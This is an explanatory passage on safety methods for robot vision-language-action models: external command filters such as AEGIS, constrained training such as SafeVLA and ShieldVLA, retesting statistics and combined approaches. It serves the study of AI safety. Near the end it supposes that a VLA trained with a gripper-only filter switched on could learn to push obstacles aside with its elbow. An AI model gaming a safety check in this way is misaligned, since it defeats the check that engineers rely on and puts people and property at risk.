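
### Filters around vision-language-action models

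A VLA produces movements many times a second instead of a plan in words, so an external check has to correct the movements. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, put a command filter called AEGIS around an unmodified VLA, π0.5. The filter uses a barrier function to keep the robot's gripper away from an obstacle, but it first has to find the obstacle:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at an image of the scene and names the object most likely to be in the way.
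2. An object detector finds that object in the image.
3. Depth cameras turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, in case they are errors, and keeps the largest cluster of the rest.
4. The software fits an ellipsoid around the remaining points, and the filter keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, from touching it.

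Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on a simulated robot arm in 1,600 episodes of tabletop tasks with added obstacles. These are the results when the arm could both move and rotate its gripper:

| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Long tasks completed | 54.3% | 46.3% |

The filter improved task success overall, partly because knocking things over often keeps the arm from finishing its job, but success fell on long tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the network may behave erratically.

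Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the first steps identify the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose the object and the gripper. Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes. They attribute these mainly to errors in finding and measuring obstacles, not to the filter's calculation. Other parts of the arm could also hit things, because the filter constrained only the gripper.

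The proof's assumption can easily fail at the third step. If the discarded points include the handle of a mug, the ellipsoid may not cover the handle. The gripper can then hit the handle even though the filter has kept the two ellipsoids apart, as the proof requires.

Some newer filters protect more than the gripper. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* covers several parts of the arm, and *VLPSA* (2026) is meant to cover the whole body. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) corrects a whole sequence of predicted movements, since VLAs often predict several at a time. All of these filters still need the obstacles' locations as input.

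RoboGuard and AEGIS therefore both combine a small part that engineers can verify with larger parts that they can only test:

| Check | What engineers can verify alone | What they can only test |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | The logic checker | The map and the LLM that writes the constraints |
| AEGIS | The calculation that corrects each movement | The networks and software that identify, locate and measure the obstacle |

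Separation also makes the parts in the last column easier to test, even where a proof isn't possible, because the tests don't need the core controller. An engineer could give AEGIS 10,000 images of objects with known shapes and count how often the ellipsoid encloses the object. The result would mostly remain valid after someone retrained the VLA, although the new VLA might move the arm to where it blocks the camera's view.

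A filter loses some of this advantage if it uses signals from inside the core. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by attention, the mechanism a network uses to weight some parts of its input more than others. If the filter uses the VLA's own attention, retraining the VLA can change those signals, so engineers would have to retest the filter with each new version.

### Training safety into the model

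Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, train a VLA to complete tasks while limiting its safety violations. If *R* is the average reward for doing the task and *K* is the average number of violations in an episode, the aim is to

maximise *R*, subject to *K* ≤ *b*

where *b* is a limit chosen in advance. The method subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward. It raises the penalty when violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they are below. Zhang and colleagues set *b* to 20% of the violations recorded with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for task success.

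They trained and tested the model in simulated homes with hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects and dangerous equipment:

| Task | Violations per episode, FLaRe | Violations per episode, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find and pick up an object | 43.4 | 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

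The training reduced total violations by 84% without reducing task success. It also reduced violations in scenes designed to make every task fail, where the FLaRe model averaged about 72 violations per episode and the SafeVLA model about 2.

The limit applies only to the average number of violations per episode. If *b* is 2, a model meets it with 99 episodes that have no violations and one that has 200. In one analysis of test runs, Zhang and colleagues found none with more than 10 violations, but the training method doesn't rule out such runs.

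The model's safety also depends on its training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with the same method in simpler, one-room scenes without the special hazards, violations in the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per episode, and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Changes in lighting, colours and materials had a smaller effect. They increased object-finding violations by about 59% on average, but the total was still far below FLaRe's.

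*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe after an action. Training rewards only progress on the task when the robot can stay safe, and only pushes the VLA towards safer actions when it can't. Across five test environments, this reduced violations by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised task success by 13 percentage points.

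The second network does much the same job as a safety module, but only during training. The robot then runs the VLA alone, so engineers have no separate component to verify. Because the second network's estimates contain errors, Tayal and Nambi report safety as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

### Testing again after every retraining

If safety comes from training, testers have to run the whole model to find out how safe it is, and the results apply only to that version. Training a vision-language-action (VLA) model to fold laundry might also change how it moves near people, since the same parameters affect both.

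The amount of testing needed depends on how rare accidents have to be. If *n* independent runs produce no collision, testers can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs without a collision, which takes 50 hours at one minute per run. For 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 runs, or nearly seven months of continuous testing on one robot. If the developer retrains the model every month, a new version will replace it before those tests finish.

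A simulator can run many tests at once, but someone must still show that the results apply to the real robot. Zhang and colleagues transferred a trained model to a physical robot, where it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. The demonstration covered one task and did not measure how often the model fails.

When the safety filter is external, retraining the vision-language-action (VLA) model doesn't invalidate the proof about the filter's calculation or most tests of its obstacle detection. Engineers still have to check that the retrained model sends commands in the expected form, can't bypass the filter or exceed the speed assumed in the proof, and can still do its job.

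### What a trained model can add

One major advantage of training over a moderator is that the model can learn to propose safer alternatives. In the fridge example, a VLA could learn from demonstrations to step into the person's path, which would add an acceptable alternative to the core's proposals.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes VICS, a moderator that works without changing the VLA. VICS chooses among a few actions to which the VLA assigns high probability. It is designed to avoid "safe dead ends", actions that harm nobody but leave the VLA with no chance of finishing the task safely. In six settings on the SafeVLA benchmark, VICS reduced violations by 1.9% to 57.5%, and task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original.

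Their mathematical analysis separates the loss caused by ranking the candidates badly from the loss caused by the best workable action never reaching the ranking stage. Better ranking can't recover the second loss, which is the availability problem again, this time in a core that nobody can rewrite by hand.

VICS is also less independent of the core than RoboGuard's logic checker. Nguyen and colleagues define a dead end relative to the current VLA, so retraining the VLA can turn a dead end into a good choice and change the correct ranking of the same actions.

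### Combining training with an external filter

Training can also make a VLA work better with a filter. Hu and colleagues had noticed that a filter can push an arm into positions its VLA has rarely encountered. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They recorded people doing the same task along different paths, such as curving left or right, and trained the VLA on these demonstrations. They then ran it with a filter based on the one in AEGIS.

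The experiments used a real robot arm, two VLAs and two tasks, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. The table shows how often the arm finished the task without a collision, with 20 runs for each figure:

| Training and filter | Sponge into basket, π0.5 | Sponge into basket, GR00T N1.5 | Closing a drawer, π0.5 | Closing a drawer, GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
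| Ordinary demonstrations, filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The filter prevented collisions in all 240 runs that used it, regardless of which demonstrations the VLA had learned from. The training affected how often the arm finished the task. Every model learned from the same number of demonstrations, so the extra ones helped by adding variety.

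The models still needed the filter after training. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off for the sponge task, the π0.5 model trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs, and the one trained on paths around obstacles in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, both models avoided every collision.

The 240 runs are only a sample, and the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about one collision in 80 runs under similar conditions. A stronger guarantee requires both the proof about the filter and separate evidence that the filter locates obstacles correctly.

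That proof is independent of the training only if it does not rely on the VLA behaving well. Suppose retraining reduces unsafe commands from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, and engineers halve the filter's safety margin because it now intervenes so rarely. If the smaller margin is safe only because the VLA usually behaves well, the next retraining could make it unsafe.

Engineers can test for this mistake by replacing the VLA with a simple program that always drives the arm straight at the obstacle. If the filter relies only on its own assumptions, it should still prevent every collision. The arm would never finish a task, but this test is only about safety. Engineers could run it whenever they change the filter, without waiting for the next version of the VLA.

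Training a vision-language-action model (VLA) with the safety filter switched on can be risky. If training rewards finished tasks and the filter protects only the gripper, the VLA could learn to push obstacles aside with the arm's elbow. Huang and colleagues avoided this risk by recording all their demonstrations without running either the VLA or the filter.

A household robot could combine the two approaches in the same way. Suppose its VLA learns to move in front of people who are walking towards a hole, and does so in 90 of 100 simulated emergencies. After an update, it might do so in only 70. A verified filter would still stop the robot from driving into anyone, as long as its assumptions held, but engineers would have to rerun the simulations to discover the drop in rescues.
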